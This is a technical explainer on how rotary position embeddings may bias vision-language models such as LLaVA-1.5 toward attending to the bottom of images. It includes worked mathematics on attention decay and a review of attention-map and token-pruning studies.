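# Rotary position encoding and spatial bias in how vision-language models attend to image patches

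## How does an image become a sequence, and how does a rotary embedding mark places in it?

A vision-language model is a neural network that takes a picture and a text, usually a question or an instruction, and writes a text in reply. Most such models combine a vision encoder, which turns the picture into a list of vectors, with a large language model, which processes those vectors alongside the text. A language model works on a sequence, but a picture has two dimensions and no natural first or last part. The designers therefore have to choose an order for the picture's parts, and the language model needs a way to mark each part's place in that order.

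Most language models mark places in a sequence with rotary position embeddings (RoPE), which Su, Lu and colleagues (2021) developed for text in *RoFormer*. *Attention Mechanisms Through the Lens of Numerical Methods* (2026) calls RoPE the most common choice for the standard forms of attention. Two research groups later concluded that RoPE makes the language model give too little attention to the top of the image. Xing, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Object Hallucination via Concentric Causal Attention*, were investigating why models name objects that are not in the picture. Endo, Wang and Yeung-Levy (2024), in *Feather the Throttle*, were studying how to discard parts of an image to save computation.

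### From pixels to tokens

*Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced LLaVA-1.5, an open model with one of the simplest layouts in the field. It consists of a vision encoder, a language model and a small network that connects them. Researchers still use it as a test bed, for instance in *From One-to-One to Many-to-Many* (2026).

The input is an image of 336 by 336 pixels. The encoder is a version of CLIP, a network that learned to match pictures with captions. *Comparison Visual Instruction Tuning* (2024) gives its full name as CLIP ViT-L/14@336px, where 14 is the side of a patch in pixels. Since 336 / 14 = 24, the encoder cuts the image into a grid of 24 rows and 24 columns, or 576 patches, and produces one vector for each. Inside the encoder, every patch can exchange information with every other, so the vector for a patch of sky already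 carries some information about the roof below it. The encoder also adds its own position marks once, at the start.

A two-layer network called the projector then converts each of the 576 vectors to the width of the language model's word vectors. The results are the image tokens. In text, a token is a word or a piece of a word. LLaVA-1.5 produces one image token per patch, while some other models merge a small block of patches into one token.

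The model then arranges the image tokens in raster order, left to right along each row, from the top row to the bottom. The question's tokens come after them. The language model, Vicuna-7B in the smaller version, passes the whole sequence through 32 layers and generates its answer one token at a time, appending each one to the sequence.

### Attention and the causal mask

Tokens exchange information inside the language model through attention. In every layer, each token's current vector yields three new ones: a query, a key and a value. To find out how much token *m* should take from token *n*, the layer computes the dot product of the query of *m* and the key of *n*, that is, it multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the products. This number is the attention score. A function called softmax turns the scores into weights, and the output for token *m* is the sum of all the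 values, each multiplied by its weight. In the notation that Su and colleagues use, with *d* for the number of entries in a query or key:

$$a_{m,n} = \frac{\exp\left(q_m^{\top} k_n / \sqrt{d}\right)}{\sum_{j} \exp\left(q_m^{\top} k_j / \sqrt{d}\right)}, \qquad o_m = \sum_{n} a_{m,n} v_n$$

Softmax makes every weight positive and makes the weights add up to 1, so a patch can gain attention only if other tokens lose some. If a token attends to three others whose scores, after division by √*d*, are 2, 1 and 0, the weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Softmax also turns differences in score into ratios of weights. Lowering one score by 0.5 cuts that token's weight, relative to the others, to about 61 per cent of what it was. A position scheme that shifted scores only slightly could therefore still skew attention over an image.

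A language model learns by predicting the next token, so a causal mask hides that token during training. Token *m* may attend only to itself and to earlier tokens, so the sum over *j* in the formula stops at *m*. This restriction is natural for text, which people read in order, but it has odd results for an image. The top-left patch can attend to no other patch, while the bottom-right patch can attend to all 576, itself included. A patch halfway down can attend to the upper half of the picture but to nothing below its own row.

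When the image comes first, the mask also prevents image tokens from attending to the question, which is later in the sequence. The model therefore processes the image tokens identically through all 32 layers, whether the user asks about the dog or the number plate. It can select what is relevant to the question only when text tokens attend to image tokens. "Text-to-image attention" means the weights that text tokens give to image tokens. Xing and colleagues call the same quantity the information flow from visual tokens to instruction tokens.

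The causal mask lets later patches attend to more of the image than earlier ones, even in a model without position embeddings. Any explanation of a preference for the bottom of the image must account for this asymmetry as well as the rotary embedding.

### The rotary embedding

Apart from the mask, nothing in the attention formula depends on token order, so swapping two earlier tokens would leave their scores unchanged. RoPE adds position information by rotating each query and key before the layer takes their dot product. The angle of rotation is proportional to the token's position index.

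Two dimensions are enough to show how it works. Take a query and a key with two entries each, and fix an angle θ. A token with index *m* has its query or key turned by *m* times θ, through the matrix

$$R(m\theta) = \begin{pmatrix} \cos m\theta & -\sin m\theta \\ \sin m\theta & \cos m\theta \end{pmatrix}$$

Transposing a rotation matrix gives the rotation in the opposite direction. In the dot product, then, the rotation of the query partly undoes the rotation of the key, and only the difference survives:

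$$\left(R(m\theta)\, q\right)^{\top} \left(R(n\theta)\, k\right) = q^{\top} R\left((n-m)\theta\right) k$$

Rotary embedding is designed to satisfy this identity. Each token is rotated according to its own index alone, but the score depends on *m* and *n* only through their difference. If φ is the angle between the query and the key before rotation, the right-hand side equals the product of their lengths times the cosine of (*m* − *n*)θ + φ.

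For example, suppose θ is 30 degrees and the query and key are both (1, 0). If the query is at index 5 and the key is at index 3, the query turns by 150 degrees to (−0.87, 0.5) and the key turns by 90 degrees to (0, 1). Their dot product is 0.5, the cosine of the 60 degrees between them. If both tokens move 100 places later, to 105 and 103, the query ends up at 270 degrees, or (0, −1), and the key at 210 degrees, or (−0.87, −0.5), after full turns are subtracted. The dot product is still 0.5. Text before the image, such as the standing instructions that many systems place there, raises every later index by the same amount, so it doesn't affect the result of the rotary arithmetic.

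With the same query and key, the score is 0 at a distance of 3, −1 at a distance of 6, and 1 again at a distance of 12. The score from one pair of dimensions is therefore a wave that repeats every 12 positions.

Real queries and keys have many more entries, and RoPE treats them as *d*/2 separate pairs, each with its own speed of rotation:

$$\theta_i = \text{base}^{-2i/d}, \qquad i = 0, 1, \ldots, d/2 - 1$$

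The base in the original design is 10,000, though many later models use a larger one. (Su and colleagues count the pairs from 1 and write the exponent as −2(*i* − 1)/*d*, which gives the same list.) With *d* = 128, the fastest pair turns one radian (about 57 degrees) per step and completes a circle in just over six steps. A pair in the middle of the list turns 0.01 radians per step and takes 628 steps to complete a circle, and the slowest pair takes about 54,000. Across the 576 image tokens, the fastest pair completes almost 92 circles, while the slowest turns less than 4 degrees.

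The full score is the sum of all the pairs' contributions. Su and colleagues argue that this sum shrinks as two tokens get farther apart. They call this property long-term decay, and *Beyond Sequential Distance* (2026) also attributes it to RoPE. A single pair's contribution does not decay this way, so any decay must come from how the many waves add up.

RoPE rotates queries and keys but not values, so distance can change how much a token contributes but cannot directly change the content of that contribution. *Higher-Dimensional Rotary Position Embedding* (2026) notes that the rotation also preserves each vector's length. Xing and colleagues point out that the Llama family, which includes Vicuna, applies RoPE in every attention layer, while the vision encoder adds position information only once. Any effect of distance can therefore occur in each of the language model's 32 layers.

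In LLaVA-1.5 the position index is the token's place in the sequence, but the mathematics doesn't require this. A designer can give two patches the same index or number the patches from the edge of the image inwards. Some newer models replace the single index with separate ones for time, height and width.

### Distances on the grid

If the image tokens are numbered from 1 to 576 in raster order, the patch in row *r* and column *c* has index 24(*r* − 1) + *c*, and the first token of the question has index 577. The distance between the patch and that question token is the difference between their indices.

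| Patch | Row, column | Position index | Steps from the first question token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 1, 1 | 1 | 576 |
| Top right | 1, 24 | 24 | 553 |
| Near the centre | 12, 12 | 276 | 301 |
| Bottom left | 24, 1 | 553 | 24 |
| Bottom right | 24, 24 | 576 | 1 |

Each successive token of the question and answer is one step further from every patch. The hundredth text token is 100 to 675 steps from the patches, compared with 1 to 576 for the first.

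Raster order also distorts distances within the image. A patch is 1 step from the neighbour on its right and 24 steps from the neighbour directly below, although both touch it in the image. Xing and colleagues object to raster order partly for this reason. The last patch of one row and the first patch of the next are at opposite edges of the image but only 1 step apart.

The hypothesis of the two 2024 papers follows from these distances. If attention falls as the difference between indices grows, text tokens will attend more to patches near the end of the raster order, whatever the image shows. Endo and colleagues write that late image tokens score higher "purely due to their position".

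If attention declines steadily with distance, the hypothesis predicts that it should fall mainly from the bottom of the image to the top and only slightly from right to left, which is more specific than the usual summary that models favour the bottom right. The right end of a row is only 23 steps nearer to the text than the left end, while the bottom patch of a column is 552 steps nearer than the top one, 24 times as much. A strong horizontal slope could still arise in the bottom row if attention fell very steeply over the first few steps, but it would mainly affect the opening tokens of the question, since the thirtieth text token is already 30 steps from the nearest patch. A marked preference for the right side throughout the image would need some other cause.

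### Attention bias and answer bias

Two different findings are called spatial bias. The first is that text tokens, on average over many images, attend more to image tokens late in raster order than to early ones. Xing and colleagues looked for this bias in LLaVA-1.5-7B using 3,000 image-question pairs. They averaged the attention from the text tokens to each image token in the language model's first layer, then arranged the averages as a map of the image.

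The other finding is that the model answers correctly more often when the same content is in one part of the image than in another. Xing and colleagues cut an object out of a photograph, pasted it at each of 144 positions on a plain grey background, and asked the model each time whether the object was there. This experiment requires no access to the model's internals.

Attention bias and answer bias can each occur without the other, so the first may not cause the second. A patch that receives little attention may still receive enough, or later layers may make up for a skewed first one. Answers could also be worse for the top of the image because the vision encoder represents that region less well, or because the training photographs rarely had the relevant objects there. Endo and colleagues give an example of how weakly attention and scores can be related. They removed 75 per cent of the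 image tokens after the third layer of a model built on Llama 2, keeping those to which the last text token attended most. The remaining tokens clustered at the bottom of the image. Performance on RefCOCO, which tests whether a model can locate the object a phrase describes, dropped by 88.9 per cent, while performance on a common test of invented objects dropped by only 4.8 per cent.

That common test is POPE, which Li, Du and colleagues (2023) presented in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*. It consists of yes-or-no questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?", half about objects that are present and half about objects that are absent. They chose the absent objects at random, by how frequent they are in the dataset, or by how often they appear beside the objects shown. The score is either accuracy, the share of right answers, or F1, which combines the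 share of the model's yes answers that are right with the share of present objects it finds.

For free descriptions the usual measure is CHAIR, from Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, which compares the objects that a caption mentions with those actually in the picture. It has two versions, both better when lower:

$$\text{CHAIR-I} = \frac{\text{invented objects}}{\text{all objects mentioned}}, \qquad \text{CHAIR-S} = \frac{\text{sentences with an invented object}}{\text{all sentences}}$$

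POPE and CHAIR don't record where an object is in the image, and half of POPE's questions are about objects that aren't in the image. A method that raises POPE accuracy or lowers CHAIR has made the model hallucinate fewer objects, but a separate measurement by position is needed to show whether it also reduces the difference between the top and bottom of the image.

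## Does a rotary embedding make attention fade with distance?

The proposed explanation for why models neglect the top of the image relies on long-term decay. Xing and colleagues define this as a decrease in the attention weight between two tokens as the distance between them grows, and they cite RoFormer for it. In that paper, Su and colleagues derived a weaker result, that an upper limit on the size of the attention score tends to fall with distance. The score can be far below this limit, so it does not have to fall when the limit does.

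### The bound in RoFormer

The derivation treats each pair of entries as one complex number, that is, as a point in the plane that multiplication can rotate. For every pair, Su and colleagues multiply the query's number by the conjugate of the key's and call the product *h*. The size of *h* is the product of the two lengths, and its angle is the angle between query and key before RoPE rotates them. It therefore depends only on the tokens' content. The distance enters through a second factor:

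$$\text{score} = \operatorname{Re}\left[\sum_{j=0}^{d/2-1} h_j \, e^{\mathrm{i}(m-n)\theta_j}\right]$$

Re stands for the real part, or horizontal coordinate. Each exponential is an arrow of length 1 that turns as the distance *m* − *n* grows, quickly for the first pairs and slowly for the last.

The next step separates content from distance. Let *S* be the running total of the arrows, laid end to end, starting from 0. Each arrow is then the difference between two successive totals. Summation by parts moves the differences from the totals to the products, with one extra *h* at the end set to 0:

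$$\sum_{j=0}^{d/2-1} h_j\,(S_{j+1}-S_j) = -\sum_{j=0}^{d/2-1} S_{j+1}\,(h_{j+1}-h_j)$$

A sum is never larger in size than the sum of its terms' sizes, and no difference between neighbouring products exceeds the largest one. Hence

$$\left|\text{score}\right| \;\le\; \left(\max_j \left|h_{j+1}-h_j\right|\right)\,\sum_{j=0}^{d/2-1}\left|S_{j+1}\right|$$

The first factor depends on the two tokens, and the second depends only on the distance between them. At distance 0 all the arrows point the same way, so each one lengthens the running total. At larger distances the arrows fan out and partly cancel, which keeps the totals shorter. Su and colleagues don't prove this last step, but they plot the average length of the totals for a base of 10,000, and it falls as distance grows. The length oscillates around this downward trend because individual arrows repeatedly return to their starting direction.

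The bound limits the absolute value of the score, so at long distances it leaves less room for strongly negative scores as well as strongly positive ones. It is also very loose. Suppose that *h* equals 1 in all 64 pairs of a head with 128 entries. The score at distance 0 is then 64, while the bound is 1 + 2 + … + 64, or 2,080. At a distance of 576, which separates the first question token from the farthest image patch in LLaVA-1.5, the bound is still above 200. The score in this example is a sum of 64 cosines, which can never exceed 64, so the bound rules out nothing even at that distance. Direct calculation gives a score of about 15 there.

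Some descriptions of the result claim more than the inequality shows. In their summary of RoPE's properties, Su and colleagues write that the inner product itself decays. *Beyond Sequential Distance* reproduces the bound and then describes the cancellation as "strictly driving the attention magnitude to decay", which doesn't follow from the bound. *CoPE* (2026), a paper on long texts, uses narrower wording and attributes the decay to the upper bound. A post on kexue.fm, the blog of RoFormer's first author, Jianlin Su, lists the lack of explicit long-range decay among the reasons most language models use RoPE.

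### The case most favourable to decay

To see how large the effect could be, take a query and a key that are identical before rotation and have equal weight in all 64 pairs. The score at distance *s*, as a fraction of the score at distance 0, is then the mean of 64 cosines:

$$f(s) = \frac{1}{64}\sum_{j=0}^{63}\cos(s\,\theta_j)$$

Suppose also that every patch has this same key, so the patches differ only in position. The table gives *f* for a base of 10,000, with distances measured from the first question token. The last two columns give each patch's attention weight as a percentage of the nearest patch's weight. For these columns, the score at distance 0, after division by √*d*, is assumed to be 4 in a strongly matching head and 1 in a weakly matching one.

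| Distance | Patch | *f* | Weight, score 4 | Weight, score 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bottom right | 0.970 | 100% | 100% |
| 24 | Bottom left | 0.589 | 22% | 68% |
| 288 | Left end of row 13 | 0.288 | 7% | 51% |
| 576 | Top left | 0.234 | 5% | 48% |

The nearest patch gets about 19 times the weight of the farthest in the strongly matching head, and about twice the weight in the weakly matching head. So the same rotary embedding can favor nearby patches much more in one head than in another, depending on how large the scores are.

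*f* falls quickly at short distances and slowly at long ones. A smooth approximation to it falls by the same amount, ln 2 / ln(base), each time the distance doubles, as long as the distance is more than a few steps and well below the base. For a base of 10,000, that is about 0.075 per doubling. Moving from the right end of the bottom row to its left end therefore lowers *f* by 0.38, and moving from there all the way up to the top left lowers it by only another 0.35. As a result, *f* is nearly flat across the upper half of the image but has a marked horizontal slope along the bottom row.

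For the hundredth text token, *f* falls from 0.48 at the nearest patch to 0.20 at the farthest, and the ratio between their weights in the strongly matching head is about 3, compared with 19 for the first question token. An average over a long question or answer would therefore show a much weaker tilt than the first question token.

Even in this idealised case, the score doesn't fall at every step. *f* is 0.37 at a distance of 97 and 0.48 at 100, because several fast pairs that point away from each other at 97 are aligned again at 100. In the strongly matching head, the patch at distance 100 would get about one and a half times the weight of the patch at 97. Such differences between neighbouring patches can exceed the average decline over many rows.

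### The effect of the base

Raising the base slows most rotations, which flattens the curve. With a base of 1,000,000, *f* is 0.98 at distance 1 and 0.46 at distance 576. The nearest patch then gets about 8 times the weight of the farthest in the strongly matching head, and 1.7 times in the weakly matching one. *LongReD* (2025), a paper on extending the context of language models, also concludes that a larger base slows the decay of attention.

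A vision-language model normally inherits its base from its language model. Xing and colleagues give the rotation speeds for LLaVA and similar models with the original base of 10,000. Llama 3 has a base of 500,000, and *CoPE* reports that developers have widely adopted higher bases for training on long texts. In the smooth approximation, a base of 500,000 lowers *f* by 0.053 per doubling of the distance, close to the 0.050 for a base of 1,000,000. If decay causes the attention bias toward the bottom of the image, the bias should be weaker in models built on language models with higher bases, provided that they number patches the same way and their queries and keys are otherwise similar.

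### When distance leaves the score unchanged or raises it

The argument that attention fades with distance assumes that the query and key point the same way. Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024) argue in *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?* that this assumption is unrealistic, and that decay is probably not the main reason RoPE works.

If the key points exactly opposite to the query, every cosine in the sum changes sign. A score of −4 at distance 0 becomes −3.9 at distance 1 and −0.9 at distance 576, and the farthest patch now gets 19 times the weight of the nearest. More generally, Barbero and colleagues point out that the score of a misaligned query and key can increase with distance. Such misalignment may be common in practice. In *Why RoPE Struggles to Maintain Long-Term Decay in Long Sequences?*, Shen, Yin and colleagues found that decay breaks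 down in texts longer than those in training, and their experiments suggest that a high proportion of obtuse angles between queries and keys may be responsible. When the angle in a pair of entries is obtuse, that pair contributes a negative amount to the score at distance 0.

A head can also put its peak at any distance it likes, so to speak, because training sets the matrices that produce its queries and keys. In the earlier example with steps of 30 degrees, a key that starts a quarter circle ahead of the query lines up with it at distance 3 instead of 0. Barbero and colleagues extend this to all the pairs at once. For a chosen distance *r*, they construct the key by rotating each pair of the query by *r* steps, which gives

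$$\text{score}(s) = \sum_{j} \left\|q^{(j)}\right\|^2 \cos\left((s-r)\,\theta_j\right)$$

where the double bars stand for the length of the query's *j*-th pair. Every cosine equals 1 when *s* = *r*, and at no other whole-number distance do they all reach 1 together. A head with *r* = 576 would make the first question token favour the top-left patch of the image, and the second question token the patch to its right. Nothing in the rotary formula makes this harder than a peak at distance 1.

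If the content is random, with the entries of the query and key drawn independently from a standard normal distribution, the expected score is 0 at every distance. The proof uses the fact that rotating such a vector doesn't change its distribution, which also means that the spread of the scores is the same at every distance. In a synthetic experiment, Barbero and colleagues found that scores declined with distance when all entries of the queries and keys were 1, but not when the entries were random. They also saw no clear decay when they repeated a single random query and a single random key along the whole sequence, so constant vectors produce decay only if the query and key are also aligned.

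### What fades is the advantage of a match

Real patches vary in how closely they resemble the query. *Base of RoPE Bounds Context Length* (2024) compares a key that closely resembles the query with a random key at the same distance. The difference between their expected scores is proportional to the sum of cos(*s*θ) over all θ, which is 64 times the *f* in the table. RoPE therefore makes it harder for the model to tell a similar token from a random one as the distance grows. With a very small base, the sum can drop below zero, so that the random token scores higher. *CoPE* calls this effect long-term decay of semantic attention, to distinguish it from the falling upper bound.

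In an image, the position of a relevant patch affects how much attention it gets. Suppose the question asks about a dog, and the patch that shows the dog would match the query with a score of 4 at distance 0, while an irrelevant patch has a score of 0. The dog patch gets about 48 times the weight of an irrelevant patch if it is at the bottom right of the image, but only about 2.5 times if it is at the top left. The irrelevant patches have the same expected score in every row.

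This kind of loss could worsen answers about objects at the top of the image without producing much of a gradient in average attention, because most patches in most images are irrelevant to the question. A strong gradient over all patches, regardless of content, requires the text's queries to share some component with patch keys in general.

### How trained models use the fast and slow rotations

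The favourable case also assumes that every pair carries equal weight. Barbero and colleagues tested this on Gemma 7B, a text-only model whose heads have 128 pairs each. The product of a pair's query and key lengths limits how much the pair can contribute to the score. They measured these lengths in every layer, averaging over 10 Shakespeare quotations and the layer's 16 heads. The slowest pairs had by far the greatest lengths. Fast pairs had noticeable lengths mainly in the first and last layers, and Llama 3.1 8B showed similar patterns.

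Two heads in Gemma's first layer use the fastest-rotating pairs to attend almost purely by position, one to the current token and the other to the token just before it. These pairs separate neighbouring positions most sharply. A single head without a position embedding can't do this reliably. If the same token occurs twice in a row, its two copies have identical keys and must get equal weights, so neither can get more than half. Another head attends to an apostrophe only when it is the previous token. It seems to use fast pairs to detect that case and slow pairs to fall back on the marker at the start of the text when there is no apostrophe.

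Barbero and colleagues suggest that the slow pairs carry information about content, because distance disturbs them least. If so, attention decays much less across an image than in the favourable case. If a head puts all its weight in the slowest 16 of its 64 pairs, with a base of 10,000, no pair in use turns by more than about 0.6 radians over 576 steps, and the score at that distance is still 96 per cent of its value at distance 0. Even with a zero-distance score of 4, the nearest patch would get less than 1.2 times the attention weight of the farthest, compared with 19 times when the head weights all pairs equally.

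That is an extreme assumption in the other direction, and Gemma's faster pairs do carry some weight. Vicuna, the language model in LLaVA-1.5, could also distribute weight differently across the pairs. But a preference for slow pairs would always reduce the decay over these distances.

Barbero and colleagues prove, however, that in a long enough text no setting of a head with a single pair keeps attention on the right token at every position, because the rotation eventually aligns some other token with the query. On this account, a larger base helps because the slow pairs can carry content over longer distances before they turn too far. In a text of 128,000 tokens, the context length of Llama 3, the slowest rotation at a base of 10,000 would complete about two full circles. *CoPE* also describes the slow pairs as unreliable for carrying content in long texts.

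To check their account, Barbero and colleagues trained models with 2 billion parameters from scratch, leaving the slowest quarter of the pairs unrotated. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, on held-out parts of two datasets. Perplexity fell from 4.463 to 4.441 on Wikipedia text and barely changed on a collection of instructions (6.442 against 6.443). Removing the slowest rotations did no harm, but the gain was small and the context was only about 8,000 tokens. When they left three quarters of the pairs unrotated, perplexity rose on both datasets.

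### What follows for image patches

The formula on its own doesn't tell us whether text tokens attend more to the bottom of the image or to the top. It does show which quantities decide the matter. Suppose that the text queries in a head vary independently of the patch keys, and that the keys have the same distribution in every part of the image. The average score at distance *s* then depends only on the average query and the average key:

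$$\mathbb{E}\left[q^{\top} R_s\, k\right] = \bar{q}^{\top} R_s\, \bar{k}$$

Here *R* with the subscript *s* rotates each pair by its own angle for a distance of *s*. Barbero and colleagues used random vectors with an average of zero, so distance had no effect on the expected score. Patch keys come from the same projector and could share a large component, which would put their average well away from zero. The head tilts toward the bottom of the image if this average is aligned with the average query, and toward the top if it points the opposite way. It hardly tilts if the two are aligned only in the slowest-rotating pairs. A researcher could compute both averages for each head and predict its tilt before looking at an attention map.

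In the favourable case, where alignment is typical and all pairs matter, the tilt should be steepest in the rows next to the text and almost flat in the upper half. It should also weaken for later text tokens and shrink as the base increases. An even gradient from the bottom row to the top would fit this curve poorly, as would a tilt that stays the same throughout a long answer. These predictions assume a single position index per token, so they don't carry over directly to models with separate indices for time, height and width.

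Results on text suggest the effect may be modest. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) analyses a simplified RoPE head with one slowly rotating pair and finds a decay much weaker than that from an explicit distance penalty. Over several layers, the causal mask counteracts this decay by increasing the influence of earlier tokens. *HoPE* (2024) reports that models learn to favour nearby tokens only at short range, while their attention over the whole text is U-shaped, high at both the start and the end. A falling curve like the one in the table does not rise again at the start of the text, so training or some other part of the model must produce the high attention there.

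Attention maps can show whether text tokens attend more to the bottom of a real image. To find out how much of that bias is due to the rotary embedding, researchers have to change the patches' position indices while keeping the image, the token order and the causal mask the same.

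## Where in the image do text tokens direct their attention?

In LLaVA-1.5 and the few related models whose attention researchers have mapped, text tokens attend more to the bottom of the image than to the top, at least in the language model's early layers. Some researchers report that attention increases moderately from top to bottom, while others report that the upper image receives almost none. These results differ partly because the researchers make their maps differently and use different layers.

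### Making an attention map

To make a map, a researcher picks a layer and collects the attention weight that each text token gives to each image token, in every head and for many image-question pairs. The value for patch *p* is the average of these weights:

$$M_p = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{H\,T_i}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i} a^{(i,h)}_{t,p}$$

Here *N* is the number of pairs, *H* the number of heads, and *Tᵢ* the number of text tokens in pair *i*. For LLaVA-1.5 the result is a list of 576 numbers. The first 24 form the top row of the grid, the next 24 form the second row, and so on, and a colour scale shows how high each value is.

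Xing and colleagues published pseudocode for this calculation. It takes the attention matrix entries with text tokens as rows and image tokens as columns, then averages them over images, heads and text tokens. The rows start one place too late, so if the working code does the same, it skips the first text token. That token has the steepest slope of any text token in the idealised head of the previous section, so skipping it would flatten the map slightly.

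### What an average can hide

Attention heads can differ greatly in how they weight image patches, and averaging over heads hides this. Suppose 31 of a layer's 32 heads give every patch a weight of 0.0002, while the last head gives 0.01 to each patch in the bottom row and 0.0002 to the rest. The bottom row of the averaged map is then about two and a half times as bright as the rest, although 31 heads weight every patch equally. Heads with opposite spatial biases can also cancel out, leaving a flat map.

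The choice of text tokens also affects the attention map. Nearly all POPE questions begin with "Is there a", so most of their words are the same. In the first layer, a word's query is computed directly from its word vector, so "there" produces the same query in every question, apart from the rotation. A map from 3,000 such questions therefore covers many patches but few different queries. The questions are also short, which keeps all their tokens close to the image, where the idealised slope is steepest.

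Researchers often choose which image tokens to discard using only the attention from the last text token, because the model predicts the first word of its answer from that token. In a deep layer, this token can contain information from the whole question, but in the first layer it hasn't yet attended to anything, so its query can't reflect what the user asked.

A patch's position on the grid is also an imperfect guide to what its token contains, because after a few layers an image token can hold information from every patch before it. A text token could therefore learn about the top of the picture by attending to the bottom. Endo and colleagues tested whether this happens in the early layers. They recorded which tokens were kept when they discarded the rest after layer 3, then ran the model again with only those tokens from the start. Performance fell little or not at all on every task. The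 kept tokens had evidently picked up little useful information about the discarded ones in the first three layers, at least for these benchmarks.

Averaging attention maps over many images removes the content of any single picture but keeps what most pictures share. Photographs tend to have sky or ceiling at the top and people, furniture and animals lower down. If text tokens attended more to objects than to sky, the average map would be brighter in its lower half even without a positional bias. Repeating the measurement with the same photographs turned upside down would separate the two effects, since attention to objects would shift to the upper half.

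Colour can also exaggerate a difference. If the darkest colour stands for the lowest value on the map and the brightest for the highest, a twofold difference looks the same as a hundredfold one.

### The first layer

Xing and colleagues took 3,000 image-question pairs from the adversarial part of POPE, which asks about absent objects that often appear alongside the objects shown. They mapped attention with and without the rotary embedding. With it, attention declines from the lower right of the image to the upper left. The earliest image tokens don't lose attention in this way when the embedding is left out.

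Both maps come from the first layer only, which limits the result but makes it easier to interpret. Image tokens enter this layer directly from the projector, before the causal mask has affected them, and every text token can attend to all 576, so the mask can't directly produce a slope here. The slope has to come from the rotation or from differences between the patches, such as the typical content of photographs or the position information added by the vision encoder. If Xing and colleagues skipped the rotation in the trained model, both maps use the same queries and keys, and the contrast between them points to the rotation as the source of the slope.

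The contrast applies to a layer where text tokens are still isolated word vectors, so it can't show whether the slope persists in the layers where the model connects the question with the image.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *MCA-LLaVA*, made a similar map of LLaVA-1.5 from the same 3,000 adversarial pairs. They describe a much starker pattern, in which only tokens at the lower right receive dense attention and many others receive very little. They don't state which layer the map comes from, so it could show the first layer again or an average over several. The map isn't an independent replication, because two co-authors, Yun Xing and Yiheng Li, also worked on the 2024 map.

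*MCA-LLaVA* calls the plotted quantity "information flow". Xing and colleagues use this term for plain attention from text to image, but other work that *MCA-LLaVA* cites uses it for attention combined with gradients, which measure how strongly an attention weight affects the output. The two quantities can produce different maps.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues also argue that the bias comes from the model's internal mechanism rather than from training. But the slope that the rotary formula produces depends on how queries and keys align, which training determines.

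### Deeper layers

Endo and colleagues repeated their pruning test at several depths in a model that uses SigLIP, a vision encoder similar to CLIP. The test keeps the quarter of the image tokens that the last text token attends to most. Across 12 benchmarks, the tokens kept after layer 3 were on average 80.7 per cent of the way down the image.

A selection with no preference for any height would average 50 per cent of the way down the image. One that kept exactly the bottom quarter would average 87.5 per cent, the highest value possible when keeping a quarter of the tokens. The measured figure is about four fifths of the way from no bias to this maximum. A statistical test also rejected an even spread of kept tokens over the height of the image, although this adds little when the shift is so large.

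When Endo and colleagues ranked the tokens after layers 8, 16 and 24 instead, the preference for the bottom of the image weakened with depth. The later rankings also followed the question more closely, so when the text described a particular object, the tokens kept after a late layer clustered around it. On tasks that ask the model to locate an object, scores averaged 5.9 with pruning after layer 3 and 23.3 with pruning after layer 8. Pruning after layer 16 or 24 lowered scores only slightly compared with keeping every token. The scores reflect more than the bias, because a later ranking is also better at finding relevant patches and later pruning leaves the full set of tokens in place for more layers.

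Endo and colleagues explain why the bias is strongest in early layers by citing research on text models, which found that shallow layers emphasise information from short distances. They expect the same in models that process images. Their measurements stop before the last eight of Llama 2's 32 layers. The bias could return there, since the fast-rotating pairs in Gemma 7B had noticeable lengths in the last layers as well as the first.

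The averages also show which tokens passed a cut-off, not how much attention they received. If each row of patches had weights only 1 per cent higher than the row above it, a ranking would still keep the bottom rows and discard the top ones. Measuring how steeply attention changes from row to row requires averaged weights.

### The size of the slope

Zhao, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Debiasing for Token Pruning in Vision–Language Models*, measured both quantities. They numbered the image tokens in raster order, rescaled the numbers to run from 0 to 1, and fitted an exponential curve to the attention weights:

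$$f(x) = \mu\, e^{\sigma x}, \qquad x = \frac{i}{L}$$

Here *i* is the token's number and *L* is the number of image tokens. The constant μ sets the overall level, and σ is the strength of the bias. When σ is 0, the curve is flat. The fitted weight at the end of the sequence is e^σ times the weight at the start. They fitted a second curve of the same form to how often a pruning method kept the token at each position.

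They report σ for four pruning methods rather than for different models, so the values show how much σ depends on how a method collects attention. FastV, which Endo and colleagues examined, ranks tokens once, at an early layer. PyramidDrop also uses the last text token but prunes at several layers. SparseVLM averages over selected words of the question. HiMAP uses attention from text in the shallow layers and attention between image tokens in the deep ones. The table gives the results on POPE, with ratios calculated from σ.

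| Method | Attention from | σ, attention | End-to-start ratio | σ, selection | End-to-start ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FastV | Last text token | 0.96 | 2.6 | 2.73 | 15 |
| PyramidDrop | Last text token, several layers | 1.45 | 4.3 | 2.51 | 12 |
| SparseVLM | Selected question words | 1.52 | 4.6 | 2.07 | 7.9 |
| HiMAP | Text, then image tokens | 1.00 | 2.7 | 3.06 | 21 |

Across all four benchmarks, σ for attention ranges from 0.70 to 1.52, so the fitted weight at the bottom of the image is 2 to 4.6 times the weight at the top. This slope is clear but moderate, whereas *MCA-LLaVA* describes most of the image as sparsely attended. That description may hold for another layer, or the paper's colour scale may make a slope like this one look extreme.

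Token selection usually exaggerates the spatial bias in attention. With FastV on POPE, a 2.6-fold difference in attention becomes a 15-fold difference in how often a token is retained. The exception is SparseVLM on ScienceQA, a set of science questions with images, where the bias is almost equally strong in attention (1.44) and selection (1.42). Studies that report only the retained tokens, such as the one by Endo and colleagues, will therefore tend to overstate the bias in the attention weights.

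Comparing the methods doesn't clearly show which text tokens have the strongest bias. FastV has a smaller σ for attention than SparseVLM on every benchmark, which would fit a gentler slope for the last text token than for the words of the question, since the last token is farther from the image. But PyramidDrop also uses the last text token, and its values are closer to SparseVLM's. The methods differ in layers as well as tokens, so the comparison can't separate the two effects.

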